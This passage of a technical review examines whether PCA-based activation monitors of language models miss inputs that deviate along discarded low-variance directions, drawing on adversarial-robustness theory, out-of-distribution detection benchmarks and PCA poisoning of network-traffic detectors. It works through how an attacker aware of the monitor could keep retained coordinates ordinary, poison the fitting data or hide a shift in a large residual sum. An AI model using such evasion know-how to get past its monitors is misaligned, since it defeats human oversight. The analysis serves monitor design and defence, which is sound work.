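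Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the leftover weights stop mattering once training has fully converged, but grant that real training always stops before then. Their own explanation distinguishes on-manifold changes, which stay within the directions where the data's real signal lies, from off-manifold changes, which leave those directions. Changing a handwritten 5 so that it looks like a 3 is on-manifold, while faint background changes that make a classifier label the 5 as a 3 are off-manifold.

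Their data fall into k clusters whose signal occupies d dimensions of a D-dimensional space. Each cluster also has its own random offset, with components in the other D − d dimensions. They again assume a two-layer network, but they train both layers to convergence and require nearly perpendicular cluster centres and small noise. The trained weights are then combinations of the training inputs, including their offsets. For normal inputs, the offsets only add a constant, but an attacker can change that constant by moving off-manifold.

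As the gap D − d grows, the largest change the attacker has to make to any single coordinate shrinks towards zero, but the overall length of the change levels off at a value similar to, or slightly above, the length of an on-manifold attack. The theorem is therefore worrying for images, where an attacker wants each pixel to change imperceptibly. For a language model's activations, the overall length seems more relevant because nobody looks at individual coordinates, and by that measure off-manifold attacks have no clear advantage.

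PCA also doesn't necessarily discard an off-manifold direction. The vulnerable direction in this theorem is a combination of the cluster offsets, so the data vary along it from one cluster to the next. If the offsets are as large as the assumptions allow, PCA fitted to all the clusters together could well retain it.

Haldar and colleagues tested the prediction by adding dimensions that carried no information. Padding images of handwritten digits with a grey border made convolutional networks easier to fool. Networks that told dogs from churches became more vulnerable as the resolution of the photographs rose from 64 to 320 pixels a side, although their accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at about 99%. In simulations, smaller starting weights and weight decay reduced the vulnerability only slightly.

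Neither theorem covers transformers, and both concern the network's input, whereas a monitor of a language model reads a middle layer. The activations there usually have some variance in every direction, so training does change the weights that Melamed and colleagues assume it leaves unchanged. The theory still offers a reason why a network might respond to a direction that doesn't help it perform its task.

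### Fooling image classifiers through low-variance directions

Pfrommer and colleagues tested whether ordinary image classifiers are vulnerable to changes along the directions PCA discards, since their certificate depends on removing those directions. They gave an attacker full access to a classifier but allowed changes only in the subspace outside the top principal components. The top components, which the attacker could not change, held 99% of the variance in CIFAR-10's small photographs and 95% in SVHN's images of house numbers.

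The restricted attack needed a per-pixel limit roughly four times as large to succeed about as often as an unrestricted one. It did far better than random noise of the same size, so the classifier was responding to specific low-variance patterns, not just to noise. With a limit of 32/255 per pixel, people could still easily recognise the altered images, which looked less distorted than those from an unrestricted attack with the same limit.

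About 620 principal components hold 99% of the variance in CIFAR-10. Restricting the attack to the remaining components left some 2,450 of 3,072 dimensions, but the change to the image still had to be four times as large. An attacker with no detector to avoid would have no reason to accept that restriction. If a detector used only the top 620 components, however, the restricted change would leave its score exactly the same. In a language model, the fourfold increase in size might matter little to the attacker, because nobody has to mistake the altered prompt for the original.

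### Whether text can move activations that far

Pfrommer and colleagues' attacker could set every pixel, whereas a user of a language model can only choose the text.

Text can move activations along low-variance directions to some extent. If a direction has any variance on normal data, normal inputs already move the activation along it, typically by about one standard deviation. Rewording a request also changes the low-variance remainder of the activation. Guda tested 14 questions, each in 16 versions that differed in wording, clutter and formatting but not in meaning. In seven of ten models, versions of the same question were less alike within this remainder than different questions were.

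However, the remainder varied along only 33 to 65 effective dimensions, out of thousands, across all 224 prompts. Ordinary rewording shifts activations within a small part of the space and keeps them in the normal range, whereas the attack in the worked example needed a shift of ten standard deviations.

Mishra and colleagues' theorem about exact matches gives no reason to think the discarded directions are harder to reach than the retained ones, because it applies equally to shifts inside the retained subspace and even to a shift of a billionth of a unit.

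Another result in the paper is that even if someone chooses a steering vector so that one token's activation exactly matches that of a real prompt, the match almost surely fails at the next token. The experiments also tested whether a real prompt could approximately match the steered activations, by putting worked examples of the desired behaviour in front of it. The resulting activations remained far from the steered ones in both the prompt and the response. This is better evidence of a practical gap than the theorem, but it comes from a few ways of constructing prompts, not from an optimised search.

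Rough arithmetic suggests that an attacker's chance of finding a prompt that looks average to the monitor depends heavily on how many tokens the monitor reads. Suppose the monitor keeps 100 components and reads a single token, and the attacker wants every retained coordinate within a tenth of a standard deviation of its average. If the coordinates were independent and normally distributed, about one activation in 10¹¹⁰ would qualify. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁴¹ prompts of 30 tokens, so a vast number would qualify if prompts behaved like random draws. If the monitor reads every token, each additional token gives the attacker about 50,000 choices but adds 100 conditions, so keeping the coordinates this close to average at every token soon becomes impossible.

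A real attacker needs only a score below the threshold, not such a close match. Wen and colleagues' adaptive attack on a PCA-based probe found prompts that did this about half the time while Qwen3-4B still followed the injected instructions. Those prompts may have worked by moving the retained coordinates in ways the probe ignored. To show that the discarded directions helped, researchers would have to search for prompts that keep the retained coordinates close to normal and still produce the forbidden behaviour, which neither Wen and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues did.

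## Do unusual inputs show up in the discarded directions?

PCA can weaken a monitor even when nobody is trying to evade it. If unusual inputs differ from normal ones mainly along low-variance directions, a monitor that keeps only the top components will miss some inputs that a monitor on the full activation would catch. Most measurements of this loss come from out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers.

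### Splitting the Mahalanobis distance

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested a ResNet, a common convolutional network, trained to sort CIFAR-10's small photographs into ten classes. Its final activations have 512 dimensions. For unfamiliar inputs, they used SVHN's photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes.

They started from a detector that Lee and colleagues had proposed in 2018. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from an activation h to the mean μ_c of each class c, and uses the smallest as its score:

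score = min over c of (h − μ_c)'Σ⁻¹(h − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class means, pooled over all classes. PCA on Σ turns the score into a sum with one term per component. The partial Mahalanobis distance adds up only the terms in a chosen set S:

partial score = sum over i in S of yᵢ²/λᵢ

where yᵢ is the coordinate of h − μ_c along component i, for the nearest class. Kamoi and Kobayashi compared components 1 to 9, which held about 70% of the variance, with components 10 to 512. They also tried a simpler version that ignores the classes, using ordinary PCA and the distance from the overall mean.

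| Components in the score | AUROC, distance from nearest class mean | AUROC, distance from overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 512 | 93.92% | 93.92% |
| 10 to 512 | 94.05% | 93.94% |
| 1 to 9 | 88.09% | not reported |

Dropping the top nine components did not make detection worse. Keeping only those nine roughly doubled the chance of ranking a house number below a CIFAR-10 photograph, from 6% to 12%, though they still carried most of the signal.

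A monitor fitted to unlabelled prompts has no class means to subtract, so the right-hand column is the closer match. Its bottom cell matters most for a PCA monitor, but the nearest available figure is 89.33%, for the ordinary distance from the overall mean. That distance depends mostly on high-variance directions.

The comparison also sets 503 low-variance directions against nine high-variance ones, and the difference in number alone can affect the result. Suppose the coordinates of normal images are independent and Gaussian, and unfamiliar images have 1.5 times the normal variance along every component. If each squared coordinate is divided by its normal variance, the sum over m components averages m for normal images, with a standard deviation of √(2m), and 1.5m for unfamiliar ones. The gap between these averages is about one standard deviation with nine components and about eight with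 503. The low-variance components could therefore detect unfamiliar images better as a group even if no single one were more informative than a high-variance one. Kamoi and Kobayashi's comparison does not separate the effect of the number of components from how informative each one is.

### Why good directions for the task can be poor for detection

In a separate experiment, Kamoi and Kobayashi applied PCA without removing the class means and trained a simple classifier on the resulting coordinates. It reached 94.1% accuracy both with all 512 components and with just the first nine. With just components 10 to 512, it reached 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

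These nine components differ from the nine that scored 88.09% in the table. That PCA describes how images vary within a class, while this one also includes how the classes differ from one another. The right-hand column of the table uses this second PCA, so components 10 to 512, which were nearly useless for classification, detected house numbers as well as the whole activation did.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) gives a reason to expect this in image classifiers. The covariance of the activations is the sum of two parts:

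Σ_total = Σ_between + Σ_within

The first part describes how the class means spread around the overall mean, and the second how images spread around their class mean. With C classes, the first part occupies at most C − 1 directions, because the class means' weighted deviations from the overall mean sum to zero. Training pushes the classes apart and often shrinks the variation within each one. In the extreme case, nearly all the variance lies in those C − 1 directions (nine for CIFAR-10). PCA then keeps the directions that separate the known classes, and an unfamiliar image can look ordinary in those directions because the classifier still assigns it to one of the classes.

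Kim and Yoon (2026) tested part of this account in *MahaVar* by measuring the share of an activation's squared length that lies in the span of the class means. The average share was larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones in all 22 combinations of network and dataset they checked, each with at least as many dimensions as classes. Activations from unfamiliar images therefore had a larger share outside that span on average, though an average difference can be too small to separate individual images.

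The finding also appears in tasks where the anomaly is a small physical defect. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) fitted a Gaussian to a pretrained network's activations on images of flawless industrial products. Components that varied little across these images revealed defects very well. Keeping only the high-variance components reduced false alarms but made detection worse. *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* (2026) builds a detector on the same idea. It combines the activations for several types of input and selects the lowest-variance components, which together explain less than a chosen percentage of the variance and which a PCA monitor would drop. It then treats deviations along these components as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

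The usual check would not reveal this problem to someone designing a monitor. A designer who chose the number of components by confirming that a classifier still works, as in the test on machine-generated text described earlier, would have kept nine components of this ResNet and seen no loss in the classifier's performance.

### A score from the null space of the weights

PCA is not the only way to find directions that a classifier's task leaves free. Cook and colleagues take them from the weights. Their method, null space analysis (NuSA), measures how much of an activation a layer's weight matrix W can read:

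NuSA(h) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖, where P = W'(WW')⁻¹W

The matrix P projects h onto the directions that W uses, so the score is the cosine of the angle between h and those directions. The detector flags low scores. An activation with half its squared length in the null space scores about 0.71, and one entirely in the null space scores 0.

Cook and colleagues also add the score, summed over layers and multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. This is puzzling, because minimising that loss lowers the scores of normal training images towards the values that mark an outlier. They explain this by saying that training should push everything except the known classes into the null space.

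One test of NuSA ran a small network on CIFAR-10 activations from a larger one. It treated five classes as known and the other five as outliers, and covered all 252 possible splits. NuSA beat several standard outlier detectors but lost to three that compare each activation with its neighbours or measure angles between data points. Classification accuracy hardly changed. However, the larger network had been trained on all ten classes, so its activations already represented the outliers, which makes this an unusual test of unfamiliarity.

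An attacker gains nothing by moving an activation along a null-space direction, but unusual inputs may move it that way as a side effect, so the direction can still help a detector. The fact that a direction reveals unusual images therefore doesn't mean that the model's behaviour depends on it.

### Combining the residual with the classifier's outputs

*ViM*, short for virtual-logit matching, adds information about the classes to the residual score. A logit is the number a classifier computes for each class before turning these numbers into probabilities. Wang and colleagues invent one more class, "unfamiliar", and give it a logit proportional to the length of the residual:

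l₀ = α‖r‖

Here r is the part of the activation outside the top principal directions. Their PCA measures activations from a point computed from the final layer's weights, not from the data's mean, but otherwise this is the residual score from the first section. The constant α is the average largest logit on training images divided by the average residual length, which puts the new logit on the same scale as the others. The score is the probability of the invented class:

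ViM = exp(l₀) / (exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_C) + exp(l₀))

Suppose the largest logit averages 20 and the residual averages 4, so α is 5. An image with a largest logit of 20 and a residual of 3 gets l₀ = 15 and a score below 1%, if the other logits are negligible. An image with a largest logit of 15 and a residual of 5 gets l₀ = 25 and a score above 99.9%. Ranking images by this score is the same as ranking them by

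α‖r‖ − ln(exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_C))

so a long residual raises suspicion and confident class logits lower it.

Wang and colleagues tested the score on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These are the AUROCs for BiT, a convolutional network, on four sets of unfamiliar images.

| Score | OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | Texture (surfaces and patterns) | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | ImageNet-O (chosen to fool detectors) |
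|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 84.16% | 79.80% | 87.92% | 57.12% |
| Residual | 80.58% | 97.66% | 76.76% | 81.57% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.10% | 97.33% | 85.70% | 80.37% |
| ViM | 91.54% | 98.92% | 89.30% | 83.87% |

The residual alone was excellent on textures but worse than the classifier's own confidence on iNaturalist, because the residuals there were short. They averaged 4.65, the lowest of the four sets, compared with 8.16 on textures. An unknown plant species resembles the plants in ImageNet, so little of its activation falls outside the top components, and what distinguishes it lies largely in the directions that separate classes.

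The pattern depended on the network as well as the images. On ViT, a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the residual's AUROC was 98.57% on iNaturalist and lowest on ImageNet-O, at 88.23%.

Comparing NuSA with the residual also compares the directions the weights ignore with those PCA discards. On BiT, NuSA reached 95.50% on textures, two points below the residual, and it also did worse on iNaturalist. The data's low-variance directions were therefore somewhat more informative than the final layer's null space, though the gap on textures was small.

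The ImageNet-O column is the closest to an adversarial test. The dataset consists of natural images selected because they fool detectors. The classifier's confidence barely beat guessing on them, while the residual kept an AUROC above 80%. But the images weren't selected for short residuals, so this result doesn't show that the residual would still work on images chosen to evade it.

### The useful part of the spectrum differs by model

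In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz found that unusual inputs don't always show up in the low-variance directions, so keeping those directions won't always be enough to catch them. They computed the Mahalanobis distance on a range of vision transformers, using only the first K components and then only the last K, for different values of K.

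Some models came close to their best performance with only a few top components, while others needed most of the spectrum. For a ViT trained on the larger version of ImageNet, the best results came mainly from the low-variance components. Using only the first K components gives a retained-only score, so PCA would barely reduce performance for the first kind of model but would reduce it considerably for the others.

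Janiak and colleagues also measured how far unfamiliar images depart from familiar ones along each component:

Sᵢ = (average yᵢ² on unfamiliar images − average yᵢ² on familiar images) / λᵢ

A large Sᵢ in many directions did not guarantee good detection. One version of the BEiTv2 model had a larger Sᵢ than another in many directions, yet it detected unfamiliar images no better, and sometimes worse. Sᵢ compares averages, but detection also depends on how much the scores of individual images overlap. Plots of average deviations by component, which several papers offer as evidence for low-variance directions, are therefore weaker evidence than measured detection rates.

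A modification called the relative Mahalanobis distance makes the case for low-variance directions look still less general. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports that the ordinary distance often fails on unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data. Its remedy is to subtract the distance from the overall mean:

relative distance = min over c of (distance from class c − distance from overall mean)

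Both distances are squared Mahalanobis distances, each with its own covariance matrix. In coordinates that make the variation within classes uncorrelated and equal in every direction, the two distances have identical terms wherever the class means coincide, and those terms cancel in the relative distance. With ten classes, at most nine directions are left. The relative distance therefore ignores the directions that carry no information about the classes, which worked best in Kamoi and Kobayashi's test. Ignoring them improved detection on several tasks with similar-looking inputs. The two results are compatible because house numbers look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. Very different inputs may differ from the training data in any direction, while an unfamiliar input that resembles a known class may differ from it mainly along directions the classifier uses.

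ImageNet has more classes than many of these networks have dimensions, so the cancellation on ImageNet need not be exact in any direction. Across the 21 models for which Janiak and colleagues give full results, the relative distance reduced the average error rate from 40.4% to 38.3%. This rate is the share of one group of images that the threshold misclassifies when it classifies 95% of the other group correctly. For DINOv2, a network trained without labels, the relative distance raised the rate from 33.8% to 41.4%.

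PCA can improve detection with the Mahalanobis distance. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) projected activations onto their top components before computing various scores. On convolutional networks, this improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, which they attribute to removing directions that mostly add noise. The result seems to conflict with Kamoi and Kobayashi, who also used convolutional networks, but the two papers differed in how much they discarded. Kamoi and Kobayashi kept nine components of the within-class variation, with about 70% of the variance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier applied PCA without removing the differences between classes, and kept enough components to reach a variance target. Even with PCA, the Mahalanobis distance was never among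 the best scores on these networks.

In their wider comparison of 22 scores, the ranking again depended on the network. On fine-tuned vision transformers, residual and reconstruction scores were in the leading group at every degree of unfamiliarity. On convolutional networks, scores based on the classifier's outputs or decision boundaries mostly did best.

The Mahalanobis distance may also fail when an anomaly lies in high-variance directions. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) examined image artefacts of different colours and found that very dissimilar artefacts could be harder to detect than similar ones. Its proposed explanation is that colour differences already account for much of the variance on normal images, so the Mahalanobis distance gives even a large colour shift little weight.

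### Unequal variance within the residual

The residual score weights all discarded directions alike, although their variances can differ enormously. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to the residual itself. They trained a small autoencoder on the activations of normal medical images and took the residual r = h − ĥ, where ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. Their score is

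MaRS = r'Σ_r⁻¹r

where Σ_r is the covariance matrix of the residuals on normal images.

To see where unfamiliar images stood out, they applied PCA to the residuals from a set of tumour-tissue images. Fewer than a third of the components held over 90% of the residual variance. For each component, they divided the average squared residual on unfamiliar images (breast-cell samples) by the average on familiar ones. This ratio was, on average, 1.64 times larger for the low-variance components than for the high-variance ones.

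The figure compares two parts of the residual, which is what the autoencoder failed to reproduce, rather than the retained and discarded components of an activation. It also comes from one pair of datasets, on an easy task. An ordinary PCA residual already had an AUROC of 100.00% on the group of tests that includes these breast-cell samples, so weighting the directions differently could not have improved the result.

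Across all five tests, which also covered chest X-rays and skin lesions, MaRS averaged 86.01%. The autoencoder's residual without the weighting averaged 81.56%, so the weighting helped considerably. However, the simpler PCA residual averaged 85.03%, only about one point below MaRS. On skin lesions, no method exceeded 59.24%, which is not far above guessing.

### Benchmarks where these scores do poorly

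A detector with access to the low-variance directions can still perform poorly. Kim and Yoon compared many scores on a standard benchmark and averaged the AUROCs over several sets of unfamiliar images. For ImageNet, they also averaged over three networks.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 89.94% | 78.71% | 80.75% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.12% | 66.85% | 80.24% |
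| ViM | 90.07% | 79.16% | 85.93% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.80% | 82.75% | 87.75% |

Even with every direction available, the Mahalanobis distance did worse on all three benchmarks than a score that uses one number from the classifier's output. On CIFAR-100, it did worse by 12 points.

Mahalanobis++ divides each activation by its length before fitting and scoring, but is otherwise the same as the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein (2025) introduced this step in *Mahalanobis++* after finding that activation lengths vary strongly, contrary to the bell-curve assumption behind the distance. The step improved results consistently across 44 models. In Kim and Yoon's comparison, it added 16 points on CIFAR-100 without giving the detector access to any new direction, so much of the ordinary distance's failure there came from how it used the directions it already had. Errors in estimating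 small variances can add to the problem.

No fixed adjustment works everywhere. Janiak and colleagues divided each activation by its length raised to a power, and the best power varied widely between models and datasets. It was sometimes negative, which makes long activations even longer. In Di Salvo and colleagues' tests, applying the network's final normalisation step helped the other leading scores but hurt MaRS.

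ViM, the best-performing score on BiT, did badly in those medical tests. On tumour-tissue images from different scanners, its AUROC was 45.84%, worse than guessing, while an ordinary PCA residual reached 92.09%. Using the classifier's highest probability as the score gave only 46.71% on the same images, so adding the classifier's outputs to the residual apparently made detection worse. But on iNaturalist with BiT, adding them raised the AUROC by more than 12 points.

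Tuning can hide how fragile a detector is. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tested detectors that combine Mahalanobis distances from several layers, with weights learned from examples of unfamiliar images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, one such detector detected LSUN's photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 98.2% when it had learned its weights from LSUN images, but only 43.4% when it had learned them from images of house numbers. The detector had the same directions available both times, but a designer who tested only the version tuned on LSUN would not have known about the drop.

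### Language models have no small set of classes

The main explanation for the CIFAR-10 result is that the differences between ten classes can fill only nine directions. A language model usually chooses among far more tokens than its activations have dimensions, so the differences between tokens could fill every dimension. The explanation is therefore no reason to expect that a language model's top components contain what the model needs and the rest are free to reveal anomalies.

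Kim and Yoon's results suggest that this matters even for images. Their method adds a term that relies on well-separated class means, but a network with fewer dimensions than classes cannot arrange those means ideally. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the term improved AUROC by about 1.2 points on two networks with more than 1,000 dimensions, but by only 0.3 points on one with 768.

The choice of layer also affects how well these scores work. Most use the last activations before the classifier's output, whereas a language-model monitor often reads a middle layer. When Wang and colleagues included earlier layers in the Mahalanobis distance on BiT, its average AUROC fell from 86.62% to 56%, although Kamoi and Kobayashi had found that combining layers helped on CIFAR-10. In a language model's middle layers, massive activations can also dominate the top components.

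Nobody chose the house-number images to look normal along the first nine components or the other 503. An attacker who knows the monitor, however, would look for prompts whose retained coordinates are ordinary, so the drop from 94% to 88% is not an upper limit on the drop PCA might cause under attack.

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested deliberately altered images. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, leaving out the top nine components changed the AUROC by at most half a point on each of four attacks. The detectors were trained on the same type of attack they were tested on. But these attacks aimed only to fool the classifier, unlike Carlini and Wagner's, which were confined to the top components.

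A misuse monitor also has a different target, since it is meant to detect harmful inputs rather than unusual ones. A plainly worded request for help with a cyberattack may resemble thousands of ordinary programming questions. Detecting it then depends on whether the features that mark it as harmful lie in the retained subspace, which the detection rates for unfamiliar images do not measure.

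## Does measuring the discarded directions restore detection?

An obvious remedy for a monitor that ignores the discarded directions is to measure them too, with a residual score or a Mahalanobis distance over all components. Network engineers have the longest experience with this, having monitored internet traffic with PCA since 2004. Their standard detector raises an alarm based on the residual, not on the retained components.

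### PCA monitoring of network traffic

*Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) studied two backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities. Sprint's commercial network in Europe had 49 links, and Abilene, which connected American universities, had 41. The paper computed the traffic on every link in ten-minute intervals, so a week gave 1,008 vectors with one number per link. Three or four principal components captured the vast majority of the variance, largely because traffic follows daily cycles.

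They treated those components as normal traffic. A sudden surge in traffic between two cities adds volume to every link on its route, often too little to stand out on any single link. The detector subtracts the normal components and raises an alarm if the squared length of what remains exceeds a threshold. It consistently found the largest anomalies, with very few false alarms.

In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007) ran the same detector on Abilene and on Geant, a European research network, and found it hard to tune. Small changes in the number of retained components could triple the rate of false alarms. A brief but drastic event on Geant also went largely undetected, because it was in the data used for fitting and added so much variance that the detector treated its direction as normal.

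An attacker can cause the same failure on purpose. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes an attacker who plans to flood a victim through Abilene and knows that the operator refits the detector every week. In the week before the flood, the attacker sends extra, uneven traffic along the planned route. This raises the variance along that route, so PCA tilts the retained subspace towards it. When the flood arrives, more of it falls inside the retained subspace, so the residual is shorter.

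With clean data, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. It missed 28% when an attacker who could see only the traffic at their own entry point raised the average traffic on the route by 10%, and it did little better than guessing when the increase was 20%. The attack was easier when spread over several weeks. In simulated traffic, an attacker who increased the volume by 5% a week evaded detection half the time after three weeks. Retaining more components did not help, according to the group's earlier abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008). That is unsurprising, since each extra component retained removes another direction from the residual.

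### Robust PCA

The defence in *ANTIDOTE* replaces variance with a measure that a minority of extreme values can hardly move. It looks for the directions along which the data have the largest median absolute deviation:

MAD = 1.486 × median of |rᵢ − median of r|

Here r₁, r₂, … are the data's coordinates along a direction, and the constant makes the MAD equal the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Suppose normal data have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and an attacker adds 5% of points at a distance of 20. The standard deviation rises to about 4.5, but the MAD rises only to about 1.07, so the added points do little to make a robust method retain that direction.

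With this change and a new threshold, poisoning had much less effect on nearly every route through Abilene, and performance on clean data hardly changed. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later chapter by some of the same researchers, reports that the robust detector also kept a significantly lower false-positive rate when poisoned.

"Robust PCA" can also mean splitting a table of data into a part with few dimensions and a part in which most entries are zero. Paffenroth, Kay and Servi (2018) did this in *Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks* and looked for attacks in the second part. Lai, Zou and Lerman (2019), in *Robust Subspace Recovery Layer for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, point out that this method assumes only a few entries are corrupt. If whole data points are corrupt, they recommend choosing the subspace that minimises the sum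 of the points' distances from it. PCA minimises the sum of the squared distances, so one point at a distance of 100 counts as much as 10,000 points at a distance of 1. Without the squares, it counts as much as 100 such points. The assumption that whole data points are corrupt suits activations better, because a poisoned prompt can change every coordinate.

The choice affects performance. In *Study of Anomaly Detection Based on Randomized Subspace Methods in IP Networks*, Kaloorazi and de Lamare (2017) simulated noisy traffic on 120 links and found that the version that splits the table performed poorly because measurement noise contaminated the part that should have held only anomalies.

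A robust fit can't distinguish a poisoned direction from a legitimate feature that is large but rare, so it discards both. This helps a monitor with a residual score, which then measures the feature, but a monitor that scores only the retained directions misses features that ordinary PCA might have kept.

Whether anyone could poison an activation monitor depends on where the fitting data come from. Users have no influence on PCA if the operator fits it to a fixed set of vetted prompts, and usually only a small influence if the operator refits it on live conversations. By the variance formula for rare features, an attacker who supplies one activation in a million would have to move it by about 1,000 to add a variance of 1. If the operator draws only 1,000 activations and one is the attacker's, a shift of about 32 adds the same variance.

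### Estimating thousands of small variances

The shortage of data described in the first section affects a Mahalanobis distance over all directions. If an operator fits the distance to 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,097 directions have a measured variance of zero, and the distance can't be computed because its formula divides by the variance.

The usual repair is shrinkage, which mixes the measured covariance matrix C with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

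C_shrunk = (1 − α)C + αtI

Here I is the identity matrix, t is the average variance over all directions, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Each eigenvalue λᵢ becomes (1 − α)λᵢ + αt, so none is smaller than αt, which prevents division by zero.

But the repair reduces the weight of the directions it was meant to restore. Suppose 96 directions have a variance of 100 and the other 4,000 have a variance of 0.01, all measured accurately. The average variance, t, is then about 2.35, or 235 times the variance of a low-variance direction. The table shows how much a shift of ten standard deviations along one direction adds to the squared Mahalanobis distance.

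| Shrinkage α | Shift along a high-variance direction | Shift along a low-variance direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 101 | 30 |
| 10% | 111 | 4 |

Massive activations make this worse in a language model, because a few extreme tokens can raise t, which raises the floor on every small variance.

With only 1,000 samples, all 3,097 directions with a measured variance of zero end up with the same variance, αt. Over those directions, the Mahalanobis distance is just the squared residual length divided by a constant, so it no longer gives more weight to directions with lower true variance. That weighting was its advantage over the residual score and the source of MaRS's gains on medical images.

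More data would solve this, and language models make data easy to get. Ringberg and colleagues required at least as many observations as dimensions. They had four measurements on each of Geant's 552 routes, so they needed 23 days of traffic. A language model produces an activation for every token, so a few dozen long documents yield more than 4,096 activations, although tokens from the same document are far from independent.

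Measuring the variances accurately takes many more samples. If d directions all have a true variance of σ², the measured variances from n independent samples range from about σ²(1 − √(d/n))² to σ²(1 + √(d/n))². With ten samples per dimension, they range from 0.47 to 1.73 times the true value. With a hundred per dimension, or about 410,000 activations in this case, the range narrows to 0.81 to 1.21 times. A developer can collect that many, so errors in the variances are not the main obstacle to measuring the discarded directions.

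### Why one large shift can disappear in the sum

The residual score adds up thousands of small fluctuations, and their combined variation can hide a shift that would be glaring on its own. Suppose PCA discards 4,000 directions, and normal activations vary independently along each with a variance of 0.01. The squared residual then averages 4,000 × 0.01 = 40, with a standard deviation of

0.01 × √(2 × 4,000) ≈ 0.89

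A shift of ten standard deviations along one of these directions has a length of 1 and adds 1 to the squared residual, on average. That increase is only about 1.1 standard deviations of the squared residual. The monitor would catch about 11% of such shifts with a threshold that gives 1% false alarms. The Mahalanobis distance would do no better, because all 4,000 variances are equal.

In the earlier example with three directions, the same shift scored 100 against a threshold of about 11. The difference comes entirely from the number of directions in the sum.

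| Directions in the sum | Effect of a ten-standard-deviation shift along one of them, in standard deviations of the sum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71 |
| 100 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 4,000 | 1.1 |

Measuring the residual still limits how large a hidden shift can be. The monitor would catch 99% of shifts of length 2.1, which is 21 standard deviations. Whether this limit stops an attack depends on how strongly the model responds to the shifted direction. If the model's weight on that direction is 5, as in the worked example, a shift of 1 moves the output by 5, and the monitor usually misses it. If the weight is 0.1, the same change in output requires a shift of 50, which the monitor would certainly catch.

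Detection may be worse on real residuals. Rubinstein and colleagues found that the residuals of network traffic had longer tails than a bell curve. If the residuals of activations do too, the operator needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms at 1%, and more attacks fall below it.

Splitting the sum into groups sometimes helps. Suppose the operator scores the 4,000 directions in 40 groups of 100 and sets each group's threshold so that the total false-alarm rate stays at 1%. If the whole shift falls in one group, detection rises from 11% to about 97%. But when many directions have the same variance, PCA's choice of axes among them is arbitrary, so the direction the model uses is probably a mixture of hundreds of components. If the shift spreads evenly over the groups, it adds only 2.5 to each group's sum, which is too little to detect when that sum has a standard deviation of 14.

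Averaging over tokens is more promising when an attack affects a whole prompt. If 100 tokens all shift by the same amount and their normal variation is independent, averaging the activations first leaves the shift intact but divides the normal variance by 100. The shift is then more than 100 standard deviations above the normal squared residual. Tokens in a real prompt share a topic and style, so the gain would be smaller, and averaging would hide an attack that affects only a few tokens.

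### Numerical noise at inference

Activations also vary for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Computers introduce rounding errors, which depend on the number format and on how many prompts the hardware processes together (the batch size). If these errors were as large as the normal variation along quiet directions, a monitor could not use those directions.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the errors in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size moved the activation at the end of the prompt by about 1% of its length in Llama and Qwen and 0.5% in Gemma. In float16, another 16-bit format, the change was about an eighth as large. In 32-bit precision, nearly all the Llama and Qwen activations stayed exactly the same.

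A 1% change could greatly affect a residual score. In the example with 96 loud and 4,000 quiet directions, a typical activation has a length of about 98, so a 1% change has a length of about 1. If that change were spread evenly over all directions, it would raise the variance of each quiet direction by only about 2%, but the increases across all 4,000 would add nearly 1 to the squared residual, about as much as the ten-standard-deviation attack.

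Fortunately, Khatri found that the principal components with the most variance also tended to have the most noise, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Rounding errors are roughly proportional to the numbers being rounded, which would explain this. If the noise were exactly proportional to the variance, it would add only 0.004 to the squared residual, but a rank correlation doesn't measure amounts, so the true figure could be well above that. An operator can avoid most of the problem by fitting the monitor and setting its threshold with the same format and batch sizes as the live system, because the noise then counts as normal variation.

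In Khatri's tests of supervised probes, only 0.076% of verdicts changed when two runs read the same prompt. Once the model was generating text, rounding sometimes changed which token it chose, and by the twentieth token 2.8% of verdicts differed, mostly because the text itself differed. Supervised probes need only one good direction, and scores that add up thousands of low-variance directions could be much more sensitive to rounding.

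### Other ways to cover the discarded directions

Several alternatives avoid relying on one sum over everything PCA discards.

| Remedy | Main cost | What the monitor still misses |
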